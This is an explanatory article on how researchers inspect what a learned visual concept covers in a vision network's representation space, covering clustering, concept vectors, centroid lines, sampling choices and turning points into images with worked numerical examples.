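# How to inspect what a learned visual concept covers in a neural network's representation space

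## What does it mean to ask what a visual concept covers?

In a neural network that processes images, a visual concept is a property, such as stripes or dog ears, that corresponds to some structure in the numbers the network computes. The *extent* of a concept is everything it covers: which images belong to it, how those images vary, and where membership ends. Researchers have to find the extent by inspection because a network trained to sort photographs into classes also forms groupings that nobody specified, and these may not match any English word.

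Suppose an investigator groups photographs that a network represents similarly, and one group contains zebras, striped shirts and slatted fences. "Stripes" is the obvious name for the group, but it leaves open, for example, whether tigers or checked tablecloths also belong.

### From an image to a point in space

A vision network is a chain of layers. The first layer receives the pixel values of an image. Each later layer receives the numbers from the previous layer, forms weighted sums of them and applies simple non-linear functions to the results. Training sets the weights. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an image is the image's *activation vector* at that layer. If the list has *m* numbers, they are the coordinates of a point in an *m*-dimensional space, called the layer's *representation space*. Each layer has its own space, so any statement about the "stripes" group concerns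 one layer of one network.

Parts of an image have activation vectors too. A vision transformer, the design behind most current vision models, cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compares six transformers that produce 196 or 256 patch vectors per image. Each vector has 768 entries in all but the smallest model. The difference between patch and image vectors matters for a concept like stripes, because a patch vector can represent a piece of zebra flank, while a vector for the whole photograph mixes the flank with grass and sky.

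These definitions don't guarantee that neighbouring points look alike. Raw pixel differences are a poor guide to likeness. If a pattern of black and white stripes shifts sideways by one stripe, every pixel changes, but a person sees the same pattern. Distances in a trained network's representation space are a much better guide. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgments, mostly by showing people a small image patch with two distorted versions and asking which was closer to the original. Distances between network activations predicted these choices far better than standard image-comparison formulas did. Networks with random weights did much worse than trained ones, so the improvement comes largely from training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a representation good at predicting what matters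 in the world also places similar-looking things together as a by-product.

Their test measured a narrow kind of similarity, because it compared versions of one patch. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, asked people and networks to pick the odd one out of three images. When the images came from broadly different categories, unmodified networks matched the majority human answer in only 36% to 57% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. When two images shared a category and the third did not, most of the networks agreed with people almost as often as people agree with one another. In one standard network, lizards lay near certain plants and fruits because they shared texture, colour or background. This is partly useful for someone studying stripes, because nearness can reflect a texture shared by zebras,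 shirts and fences, but it can equally reflect a shared background.

### How k-means forms a cluster

A *cluster* is a set of activation vectors that an algorithm has grouped because they lie close together. The usual algorithm is k-means. The investigator chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and *k* starting centres, often taken from the data. The algorithm then assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average, or *centroid*, of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until no vector changes cluster.

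We can illustrate the procedure with five invented patches, each represented by a vector of two numbers. We set *k* to 2 and use the zebra patch as the starting centre of cluster A and the fence patch as the starting centre of cluster B. These are bad starting centres because both patches are striped.

| Patch | Vector | Cluster after round 1 | Cluster after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra flank | (9, 2) | A | A |
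| Striped shirt | (8, 4) | B | A |
| Slatted fence | (7, 3) | B | A |
| Clear sky | (1, 8) | B | B |
| Lake | (3, 8) | B | B |

After the first round, cluster A holds only the zebra, and the centroid of B lies at (4.75, 5.75). The shirt and the fence are now closer to the zebra than to that centroid, so they move to A. The new centroids are (8, 3) for the striped patches and (2, 8) for the others, and a third round changes nothing. Each step of k-means reduces the sum of squared distances between the vectors and their own centroids, which here falls from 53.5 to 6. From other starting points, k-means can get stuck at a poor solution. The investigator chooses *k*, and with a larger *k* the fence might well have had its own cluster.

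No vector in the table is at (8, 3), because the centroid is an average and may not match any real patch. The algorithm never receives the word "stripes", which a person or another program adds afterwards.

### Clusters and directions

The article *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* traces the idea of clustering network activity to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1990 trained a small network to predict the next word in short sentences and found that its activations for nouns and verbs fell into separate clusters. Wang and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to vision. They clustered the joint activity of many neurons in networks trained to recognise objects, and found that the image patches in a cluster often showed the same part of an object. They called these clusters "visual concepts".

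A second way to represent a concept is as a direction in representation space. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start with a concept the investigator has already chosen, such as "striped". The investigator collects images of striped objects and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activation vectors apart. The classifier computes *w · h + b* for an activation vector *h*, where *w* is a vector of weights and *b* is a constant, and it classifies the image as "striped" if the result is positive. The boundary between the two classes is flat, and *w* points at right angles to it, towards the striped side. Kim and colleagues named *w* a concept activation vector, also called a *concept vector*.

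For the invented patches, *w* = (1, −1) with *b* = 0 separates the zebra, shirt and fence from the lake and sky. The zebra scores 7, the shirt and the fence 4 each, the lake −5 and the sky −7. These scores also rank the patches, which a list of cluster members does not. Kim and colleagues checked their vectors with a similar ranking. They sorted pictures of stripes by closeness to a vector for the concept "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. They also warned that any set of images, even a random one, yields some vector, so they retrained the classifier many times, typically 500, against different random images and kept only the concepts whose measured effect on the network's output stayed consistent.

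Kim's method can test only concepts that somebody has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed that restriction by returning to clusters. Its method, ACE, takes 50 images of one class, cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture textures, parts and whole objects, and passes every segment through the network. It runs k-means on the resulting vectors with *k* = 25 and keeps only the 40 segments nearest each centroid. It then uses Kim's method to score how much each remaining cluster matters to the network's prediction. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo scored as important.

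According to *Clustering for Explainability*, later methods replaced k-means with matrix factorisation. Colin and colleagues say the dominant tool is now the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. In their study, the autoencoder learned up to 7,680 directions and used 38 of them for each patch.

Clusters and directions are partly interchangeable. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field, describes how ACE's cluster centres serve as concept vectors. But clusters and directions carry different assumptions, which Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) illustrate in *Concept Activation Regions* with a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network can separate the four classes while placing tigers and zebras at opposite corners of a square, with lions and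 cows at the other two. No flat boundary then separates the striped animals from the others, so no concept vector captures stripes. Clustering would put tigers and zebras in separate clusters, and an investigator who found the zebra cluster first might mistake it for the whole concept. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, holds that some concepts are curved and multidimensional, so neither a cluster nor a direction would fit them.

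### Membership, variation and boundary

"What does the stripes cluster cover?" can mean three things, and an answer to one may be no help with the others.

Asking what a visual concept covers can mean asking which images are in its cluster. With a fixed collection of images and a fixed rule for membership, the answer is a list, but the list depends on the collection. ACE works on one class at a time, so a stripes cluster found among zebra photographs contains only pieces of zebra photographs. Striped shirts and fences can appear only if the investigator includes pictures of them in the collection.

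Asking what a visual concept covers can mean asking how its members vary. They may differ in the width of the stripes, their colour, or whether they are painted on a surface or made of separate slats. A centroid doesn't show how they vary. If the zebra, shirt and fence vectors were all ten times as far from (8, 3), in the same directions, their average would still be (8, 3). A full list of members isn't enough either, because somebody still has to work out which differences among the images go with differences among the vectors.

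The question can also be about the concept's boundary, where images stop belonging to it. Stripes shade into checks, and wide stripes into plain blocks of colour. In all the methods above, the investigator's procedure strongly affects where the boundary falls. K-means assigns every vector, however odd, to a cluster. The edge of the stripes cluster runs midway between its centroid and those of its neighbours, so it moves whenever *k* changes. In the invented example, a patch at (90, 20) would join the striped cluster although it is nowhere near a striped patch, and the direction (1, −1) would give it a score of 70, ten times the zebra's.

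ACE avoids such strays by cutting each cluster off at 40 segments, but 40 is a setting of the algorithm and has no basis in the network. Fifty images at three resolutions make about 7,250 segments, of which 25 clusters of 40 can hold at most 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to pick out which of six images did not belong with the others. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. This is good evidence that the core of a cluster is coherent, but the test did not cover the six-sevenths of the segments that ACE had discarded.

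### How a name can mislead

Most people know a concept by its name, which usually comes from a handful of images. An investigator looks at the members nearest the centroid, or those with the highest scores, and writes down what they share. Most automatic labelling methods also rely only on strongly activating examples, according to *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026). *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) doesn't use images to choose names. It gives each direction the word whose vector lies closest to it, from a list of 20,000 common English words. The top images for "striped" and several other concepts fitted their names well across four datasets. The names were less accurate when even the closest word was far from the direction.

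A name based on a few images can be too narrow. If the nine images nearest the centroid all happen to be zebras, the label will be "zebra", even though the cluster also contains shirts and fences. Random sampling is safer, but nine random images will still miss a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the cluster about 39% of the time. Looking only at the images that activate a feature most strongly can also produce too narrow a name. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a feature whose low-activation images showed green courts and line markings, while its high-activation images reliably contained a tennis ball. Someone who saw only the high-activation images would label the feature "tennis ball" and miss the courts.

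A name can also leave out something that every typical image shares. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that people who label a vector "striped" assume it encodes only stripes, when it may also encode red, or stripes on one side of the picture. They trained a network on artificial images in which the only red shapes were triangles. The concept vectors for red and for triangle then pointed partly in the same direction, and red scored as important to the class "striped triangles" on a standard test. Colour did not define that class, and the network had classified all 2,374 test images of it correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network relied on red. Similarly, a stripes vector made from zebra photographs could also encode dry grass. Looking at more zebras would not reveal this, but looking at a brown horse on the same grass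 might.

People do not reliably notice when this has happened. Colin and colleagues showed participants nine images that strongly activated a feature, along with heatmaps and a synthetic picture, and asked them to describe the feature and rate their confidence. Participants were most confident about features from the model DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, but their descriptions of those features agreed with one another less than their descriptions for any of the other five models.

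People sometimes give a concept different names because they disagree about how much it covers. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 participants to describe each concept in one word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym of it. For one set of image segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Either pair of words fits the segments shown, but only "human" or "person" would also cover a picture of a hand, and those segments were not enough to determine whether the concept does.

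## How are a concept's members projected onto a line through its centroid?

A few typical images are enough to name a cluster. To see how its members vary, an investigator can order them all along a straight line through the centroid, called a *centroid line*, and look at images from one end to the other. For the stripes cluster, one line might run from pinstripes to broad awning stripes, and another from printed cloth to separate wooden slats.

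The procedure combines standard steps (averaging vectors, projecting points onto a line and sampling along it), but the whole does not seem to come from any single paper. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) comes close with an interactive tool that draws each image as a point on a flat map of representation space. The user sets the direction of an arrow at the centre of the map, and the tool displays sample images that lie within a chosen angle of the arrow. The arrow is meant to find directions that affect the network's predictions, whereas a centroid line passes through the middle of one cluster and is meant to show what that cluster covers.

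### The calculation

The investigator first fixes a layer, a collection of images and a rule for membership, records the activation vector *x* of every member and computes the centroid *m*. The investigator then chooses a direction *u*, which is a vector of length 1. The centroid line consists of all the points *m* + *s u*, where *s* can be any number. Two numbers describe where a member is in relation to the line:

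- its *position on the line*, *t* = *u* · (*x* − *m*)
- its *residual distance*, *r* = |*x* − *m* − *t u*|

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and the bars mean the length of a vector. The member's projection, *m* + *t u*, is the point on the line closest to the member. Projection keeps only the position *t*, the signed distance from the centroid to the projection. It discards the residual distance *r* from the member to its projection. The segments with these lengths meet at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem |*x* − *m*|² = *t*² + *r*².

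The positions always average zero, because *m* is the average of the members. A member at position 0 matches the average along this line, but it can be far from the centroid in other directions.

In a made-up example, a concept has six members, each a vector of three numbers. Their centroid *m* is (3, 4, 0), and we choose the direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For member A, *x* − *m* is (−1.2, −1.6, 0), so *t* = (*x* − *m*) · *u* = −0.72 − 1.28 = −2.

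| Member | Activation vector | Position on the line | Residual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.8, 2.4, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| B | (2.4, 3.2, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| C | (3, 4, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| D | (3, 4, −3) | 0 | 3 |
| E | (3.6, 4.8, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| F | (4.2, 5.6, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The squared distances from the centroid add up to 28 and the squared positions along the line add up to 10, so the line keeps 10/28 of the variance, or about 36%. C and D are 6 units apart, farther than any other two members, but they have the same position on the line. Someone who saw only the positions would take them for near-duplicates. Reporting the residual distances as well helps prevent this mistake. These distances also matter for methods that fit a region around a line, as *Capsule Lens* (2026) does with capsules.

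### Where to sample

A cluster can have thousands of members, so the investigator looks at a sample of positions along the line. The images at these positions, in order, are the line's *trajectory*. The investigator can space the positions equally; in the example, steps of 1 give −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The investigator can also use quantiles, ranking the members by *t* and taking those at fixed fractions of the ranking, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way up.

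Equal steps and quantiles give similar trajectories when the members are spread evenly, but not when they bunch together. Suppose 95 of 100 striped patches lie evenly between −1 and 0, and the other five, which have unusually broad stripes, lie evenly between 9 and 10. The average position is 0. Five equal steps fall at −1, 1.75, 4.5, 7.25 and 10, and the middle three are where there are no members. The five quantiles all fall between −1 and 0, so the investigator sees none of the broad-striped patches.

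Images picked at equal steps along the line show how far a concept reaches and where its members thin out. They don't show how common each kind of member is, because the five broad-striped patches get as much space as the other 95. Images picked at quantiles show what most members look like, because each image represents an equal share of the cluster, but they hide gaps and rare members. A histogram of *t* next to the images provides most of the missing information. It also shows whether one odd member has stretched the range. If so, the investigator can take equal steps between, say, the 1st and 99th percentiles and look at the members beyond them separately.

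Neither rule shows how members differ away from the line. With one image per position, the trajectory in the six-member example will include either C or D at position 0, and the viewer won't know that the other exists. Showing several randomly chosen members from around each position helps. Always choosing the member with the smallest residual distance makes the trajectory smoother but also makes the concept look more uniform than it is.

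Steps that are equal in one representation space can be unequal by another measure. *ELROND* (2026) describes a test in which SDXL, a text-to-image model, generated images at equal steps along a straight line between its representations of "Person" and "Old person". The images changed smoothly, but they followed a strongly curved path in the representation space of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Measurements on 700 such paths also showed large departures from a straight line.

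Evenly spaced colours are also not always evenly spaced in representation space. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 100 hues, evenly spaced around a standard colour wheel, in models that process images and text together. The directions for greens were tightly bunched. Equal steps through that part of the space would therefore skip many shades of green, so a trajectory could show few greens even if the concept covers many.

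Comparing positions on different lines requires a common scale, because members spread out more in some directions than in others. *ConceptBasis* (2026) uses standard scores: it projects every training image onto a direction, subtracts the mean of the projections and divides by their standard deviation. An investigator can do the same with only a cluster's members, whose mean is already zero. In the six-member example, the standard deviation of *t* is 1.29, so F lies 1.55 standard deviations from the centroid. With all the training images, as in *ConceptBasis*, zero marks the average image instead of the average member, and the score measures how unusual a member is among images in general.

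### Lines from the origin or the overall mean

The choice of *u* determines which aspect of a concept's extent the line measures. The simplest choice is the direction from the origin of representation space to the centroid, *u* = *m*/|*m*|. The six-member example uses this direction, with *m* of length 5. A, B, E and F all point in exactly this direction, so their positions on the line are their lengths (3, 4, 6 and 7) minus 5. A line in this direction ranks members by how strongly they show the cluster's average pattern of activity, which is useful for deciding which images belong.

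Some methods remove this information before they form the clusters. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017) scaled every activation vector to length 1 before running k-means, and represented each visual concept by its cluster centre. If we scale the six members this way, A, B, E and F become a single point, and projecting them onto the line from the origin no longer separates them. An investigator who works with scaled vectors should therefore choose another direction.

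*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) also uses centroids as concept vectors, but it forms the clusters by repeatedly splitting one cluster into two. It checks what a centroid represents by retrieving the real examples nearest that centroid. For the class "grasshopper", the examples nearest the leading centroids showed parts such as antennae, eyes and bodies, and they were easier to label than the leading concepts from a sparse autoencoder. This result is for one illustrative class, and the nearest examples don't show what lies further along the line.

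Lines from the origin work badly if all the activation vectors in a layer share a large component, because every centroid then points in nearly the same direction, whatever its cluster contains. Subtracting *g*, the mean vector of all the images, removes this component. The direction becomes *u* = (*m* − *g*)/|*m* − *g*|, and a member's position on the line measures how it differs from an average image.

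For the five patches that k-means sorted earlier, drawing the line through the striped centroid from the overall mean instead of the origin widens the gap between striped and unstriped patches from 2.0 to 6.3. The striped centroid is (8, 3), and the mean of all five patches is (5.6, 5). On the line from the origin, the lowest striped patch is the fence, at −0.9, and the highest unstriped patch is the lake, at −2.9. On the line from the overall mean, the fence is at −0.8 and the lake is at −7.0.

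The residual distance can also reveal outliers. K-means would have put a patch at (90, 20) in the striped cluster, but that patch is about 66 from the line through the overall mean, while the three striped patches are all within 0.8 of it.

There is some evidence that networks use directions from the overall mean. Savietto and colleagues computed these directions for six colours in three models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, using synthetic images that each showed one coloured shape. They then steered the models on 60 real photographs by replacing the component for the object's colour with the component for another colour inside the model, and asked the model what colour the object was. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model named the new colour. It also gives results for directions from trained classifiers, which resemble Kim's concept vectors, and for a version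 of these restricted to a few main axes.

| Source of the direction | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid minus overall mean | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Classifier | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Classifier, restricted to main axes | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |

A classifier can learn any direction that separates its training examples, and Savietto and colleagues think that theirs learned shortcuts of this kind. The centroid directions were the most reliable overall, but in InternVL2.5 the restricted classifier directions did slightly better on colours and also did better on combinations such as "red square" (46.8% against 35.9%). In the other two models, centroids did much better on combinations.

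These results make the centroid minus the overall mean a sensible default for *u*. They don't show how the members of "red" vary along the line, because the synthetic images used a single shade of each colour.

### Lines from one centroid to another

To study a concept's boundary, the investigator can draw a line from its centroid *m* to the centroid *m′* of a neighbouring cluster. If the centroids are a distance *d* apart, then *u* = (*m′* − *m*)/*d*. K-means assigns a vector to the nearer centroid, and the squared distances to the two centroids are related by

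|*x* − *m′*|² = |*x* − *m*|² − 2*dt* + *d*².

So *m* is nearer exactly when *t* is less than *d*/2. Position on this line determines which of the two clusters a vector joins, however large its residual distance is. For the striped patches and the sky and lake patches, *d* is 7.8 and the boundary is at 3.9. Images near that position are borderline for k-means. With *k* clusters, each centroid has *k* − 1 such lines, and a vector belongs to the cluster only if it falls short of the halfway point on all of them.

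The halfway point exists even if the data has no gap there. To check for a gap, the investigator can compare the distance between the centroids with the spread of each cluster along the line. In the patch example, the centroids are 7.8 apart and the standard deviations along the line are 1.0 and 0.8, so the clusters are well separated. If the standard deviations were closer to 4, the boundary would probably cut through a continuous range of images.

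Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, clustered the representations of a network trained only to remove noise from images, without class labels. The clusters grouped images with similar details and overall layouts, but matched object categories only in part. A line between the centroids of two such clusters may therefore run between two kinds of composition, such as a centred object and a repeating pattern, so the investigator should look at the members of both clusters before naming the line's ends.

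A line between two centroids is most informative if images that people see as intermediate between the two concepts also fall between them in representation space. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) tested this with three sequences of 11 artificial images. One changed from yellow through orange to red, one from a line through a rectangle to a square, and one from a standing man through a leaning man to a lying man. Each sequence followed a straight line in the plane defined by the directions for its two end concepts.

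This is encouraging for simple properties, but a path that looks straight in one plane can still bend in the many dimensions outside it. Each sequence also changed only one property, while a zebra and a fence differ in much more than their stripes. There may be no real images halfway between a zebra cluster and a fence cluster.

### The main axis of variation

*Principal component analysis* finds directions that, unlike those described so far, depend on how the members differ from one another. The first principal component is the direction *u* for which the positions *t* have the largest variance. The second is the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. An investigator studying how members vary would usually start with the first component.

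In the six-member example, the first component is (0, 0, 1), at right angles to the direction we used before. It keeps 18/28 of the variance, or about 64%, compared with 36% for the line from the origin. But all of that variance comes from two members, C at position 3 and D at −3, while A, B, E and F are all at 0. The first component can reflect a few extreme members while most of the cluster varies in some other way, so the investigator should check the histogram of positions before naming the axis.

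*Concept Retrieval* (Nizan, Shrout and Tal, 2025) applies principal component analysis to the images of a single concept. The method starts from one query image and collects its neighbours in representation space. It looks for a neighbour whose similarities to the others have a distribution with two separate peaks, and treats the images in the higher-similarity peak as the concept's members. For the concept "a dog jumping for a frisbee", all the images showed such a jump, but its height varied along the first component, the dog's breed along the second and the distance from the camera along the third.

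The frisbee example comes close to the purpose of a centroid line, which is to show how the members of a named group vary. However, it is only one example, and Nizan and colleagues named the components by looking at them. They kept just enough components to reach 25% of the variance, and they kept at least three for the frisbee images, so the line for jump height alone must have accounted for less than a quarter of the variance. The components are also fitted to these particular photographs, and a collection with more breeds of dog could have breed as its first component.

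Other networks also order the members of a class in ways that are easy to describe. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) published activation vectors from about 1,700 vision models and examined one model closely. They reduced its vectors of 2,048 numbers to a few coordinates and looked at how each class's images spread along them. The sixth coordinate ordered ships by size, from small private boats to container ships and tankers. The fourth separated airliners, vintage planes and fighter jets. In a collection of clothing images, one coordinate separated sandals with heels from sandals without, though nobody had labelled sandals by their heels or ships by size.

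These coordinates differ from lines through a centroid because Pandolfo and colleagues made them with UMAP, which keeps neighbouring points together but bends and stretches the space to do so. Position on a UMAP coordinate therefore can't be written as *u* · (*x* − *m*), and no single direction in the original space need correspond to it. They also interpreted the coordinates by eye. Their findings show that the model's vectors contain information about the size of a ship and the heel of a sandal. An investigator would still have to check whether a straight line through the ships' centroid puts the ships in the same order.

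### Recurring differences between samples

Large differences weigh heavily in principal components, even when they are rare. *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) instead presents a method for finding differences that recur between many pairs of samples. The paper relates this idea to the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's view of concepts as differences.

The six members show how the two approaches can disagree. In six of their 15 pairs, the two members differ purely along (0.6, 0.8, 0), and no other direction accounts for more than two pairs. Only C and D differ purely along (0, 0, 1), the first principal component. Counting recurring differences would therefore select (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction we started with.

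Cornet and colleagues start with the activation vectors of *N* samples from a whole dataset. They pair the samples at random, using each sample once on each side of a subtraction, to get *N* difference vectors. They then group the differences with k-means and use the centroid of each group as a concept vector. This vector represents a change, such as adding stripes, whereas the centroid of a cluster of the activation vectors themselves represents an average image.

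Plain k-means produces many near-copies of the same concept here because, for some difference vectors, most samples project close to zero while a few project to very large values. Cornet and colleagues measure this lopsidedness by the skewness of the projections, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. They reverse any difference vector with negative skewness, since only the axis matters, and then weight each vector by one over its skewness.

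The researchers evaluated the resulting concept vectors with a measure called *probe loss*. For every labelled property in a dataset, such as the artist of a painting, they trained a simple classifier on each concept vector separately, using only one number per sample, its projection onto that vector. The probe loss for a property is the lowest prediction error among all the concept vectors, so a low value means that at least one vector captures the property well.

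The comparison covered 874 properties in images, text and audio, which Cornet and colleagues grouped into 20 tasks. Their method had the lowest probe loss of the unsupervised methods on 13 of the tasks, including six of the eight that involved images. In the vision model DINOv2, its probe loss for object categories was 0.0055, compared with 0.0096 for the best sparse autoencoder and 0.0044 for a method that used the category labels.

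They also varied the parts of the method, using CLIP's activation vectors for paintings and the task of recognising the artist. Weighted k-means had a probe loss of 0.0119 on differences and 0.0133 on the ordinary activation vectors. The concept vectors from ordinary activations were also much more redundant. Their most similar pairs had a cosine similarity of about 0.87, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.57 for the vectors from differences.

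One likely reason for the improvement is that subtracting one activation vector from another cancels whatever all the vectors have in common. Subtracting the overall mean would also do that, but the comparison doesn't include a version with the mean removed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes specifically from using pairwise differences.

Without the weighting, k-means on differences had a probe loss of 0.0128 and produced far less varied concept vectors. So the choice of weights mattered about as much as the choice between differences and ordinary activations.

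An investigator can use one of Cornet and colleagues' concept vectors as *u* and the centroid of the stripes cluster as *m*, although Cornet and colleagues did not draw lines through cluster centroids themselves. The trajectory would then show how striped images vary along a distinction that also applies to many other images, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes. To find differences specific to stripes, the investigator would take the pairs only from within the cluster. The probe-loss results don't cover that use, because they show that some vector out of 6,144 separates a property people had already labelled, and the variation within a cluster often has no label.

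With so many directions to choose from, some will produce an orderly trajectory by chance. Janik and Sankaran addressed a similar problem in searching for concepts with a method from genetics, where researchers test thousands of genes at once and expect most to be irrelevant. They drew 500 random directions in the representation space of a small network trained on simulated data. For each direction, they measured how much its influence on the network's prediction varied from sample to sample, then kept only the directions whose scores stood out from the rest. For two classes separated mainly by a horizontal boundary, most of the directions they kept ran vertically, across the boundary. An investigator can similarly check a promising centroid line by comparing its trajectory with those on random lines through the same centroid.

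## How is a point on the line turned into an image?

A point on a centroid line is a list of numbers that rarely matches any image's activation vector. To see what the point represents, the investigator can retrieve a real image whose vector is close to it, or pass the point to a generative model that produces a new image. Both methods can mislead where the line crosses a region without real images, because the nearest real image may be far away and a generative model will usually still produce an image.

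### Retrieving a real image

"Close" can mean two things here. The investigator can look for the member whose position *t* is nearest to the chosen position *s*, or for the member at the smallest full distance from the point *m* + *s u*. By Pythagoras' theorem,

|*x* − (*m* + *s u*)|² = (*t* − *s*)² + *r*²,

so only the full distance takes account of the residual distance *r*.

The two rules give different images in the six-member example. At position 0, choosing by position returns C or D, 3 units away, while choosing by full distance returns B or E, 1 unit away. Choosing by full distance never returns C or D at any point on the line, because another member is always closer. The trajectory would therefore leave out a third of the concept's members. Choosing by position includes them, but neighbouring images may then differ in ways unrelated to the line.

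Choosing an image by its position along the line works only if the investigator searches among the concept's members, because an unrelated image from the whole collection can have the right position but be far from the line. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) used position to examine the images at one extreme, those with the largest projections along a concept vector. Full distance is more useful for checking whether any real image is near a point.

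Gaps are easy to miss with either rule. None of the earlier 100 striped patches lay between 0 and 9 on the line. At the five equal steps (−1, 1.75, 4.5, 7.25 and 10), retrieval by position returns patches at about −1, 0, either 0 or 9, 9, and 10. The viewer sees ordinary stripes followed by very broad ones, and can't tell there is a gap unless the investigator prints each image's own position beside it.

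Even a large collection is sparse in a space with many dimensions. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) searched more than 120,000 photographs for the nearest neighbours of 100 others in CLIP's representation space. The mean squared distance was 1.3, or a distance of about 1.1, while the 100 photographs' own vectors had an average length of only 2.1. For another 100 photographs, a search among ten times as many images found neighbours that were hardly any closer. A reasonable rule is to leave a position blank if the retrieved image is much farther from it than a member usually is from its nearest neighbour.

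### Walking through a generator's own space

Generative models could turn points along a line into images before anyone connected these models to classifiers. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image, while another is trained to tell generated images from real ones. The list is a *latent vector*, a point in the generator's *latent space*. Moving the point along a line gradually changes the image.

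Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, asked people to describe such changes. They took 64 random latent vectors and computed 20 directions for each, choosing directions that changed one layer of the generator as little as possible so that each would alter fewer things at once. They then generated before-and-after images for all 1,280 directions in four kinds of scene: cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets. Online workers wrote 5,120 descriptions of what had changed. The researchers treated each direction as a sum of the directions for the words in its description, which let them solve for a separate direction for each word, such as "snow" or "festive".

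People then saw four altered versions of a new image and picked the one they thought had changed in the named way. They were correct 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 39% when the direction came from one kind of scene and the image from another. The same word can describe different changes in different scenes. For example, making a kitchen brighter may mean adding lamps, while making a cottage brighter means strengthening the sunlight.

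Directions in a GAN's latent space describe what the generator can vary. A classifier may ignore some of those changes, so moving along these directions reveals little about a concept in the classifier's representation space.

### Translating from the classifier to the generator

To draw points from the classifier's space, the investigator needs a translator between the two spaces. A typical procedure has four steps:

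1. Choose a classifier and a generator trained on similar images, and keep both fixed.
2. Pass each training image through the classifier to get its activation vector *h*.
3. Train the translator *T* to turn *h* into a latent vector from which the generator *G* redraws the image, so that *G*(*T*(*h*)) resembles the original.
4. Give the translator points from the line, *m* + *s u*, in place of *h*.

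The translator learns only from real images. In the last step it may receive vectors unlike any in its training.

*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) describes VisCoIN, a concept-based interpretable network that lets people view its concepts as images. A small network computes the strength of each concept from a classifier's hidden layers, using 64 concepts for faces and 256 for birds or cars. A translator made of linear layers converts these strengths into latent vectors for a GAN, which generates an image from them. The training objective favours generated images that match the originals in their pixels, in a network-based measure of visual similarity and in the class the classifier assigns them. It also penalises latent vectors that are far from the generator's average.

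To inspect a concept, the user multiplies its strength by a factor λ and keeps the other concepts' strengths fixed. Because the translator is linear, the latent vector moves in a straight line as λ grows. At λ = 1, the generator redraws the original image. In one example, raising a concept's λ to 4 visibly enlarged the red eye of a bronzed cowbird. Parekh and colleagues found the changes reliable only up to a λ of 3 or 4.

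They also checked whether each concept changed different images in the same way. They generated images with the concept strongly on and with it off, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its average accuracy on new images was 83% to 86% across three datasets, compared with 70% to 83% for an earlier system. Some concepts still mixed properties, such as one face concept that increased both squinting and beards. The concept strengths contain too little information to redraw a photograph, so a separate, unrestricted output of the small network controls five of the GAN's 14 latent vectors.

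Parekh and colleagues preferred GANs because it is harder to make meaningful moves in the latent space of a *diffusion model*, which creates an image by removing random noise step by step. Other researchers avoid this difficulty by training the diffusion model to take the activation vector as an extra input. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) did this with vectors of 2,048 numbers in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*. Different starting noise gives different images for the same vector, so the investigator can generate several images of one point. The vector specifies what these images have in common, but not what varies among them.

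A walk can also start from a real image. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, recover the noise from which their diffusion decoder would redraw a given photograph, then change the activation vector along one direction. The recovered noise largely preserves pose, layout and texture, so the change is easier to see. Comparing the images before and after the change can also help correct a direction's name. An automatic method had labelled one direction "tracks", but these comparisons showed that it stood for a central view down a receding railway track, not rails anywhere in the picture.

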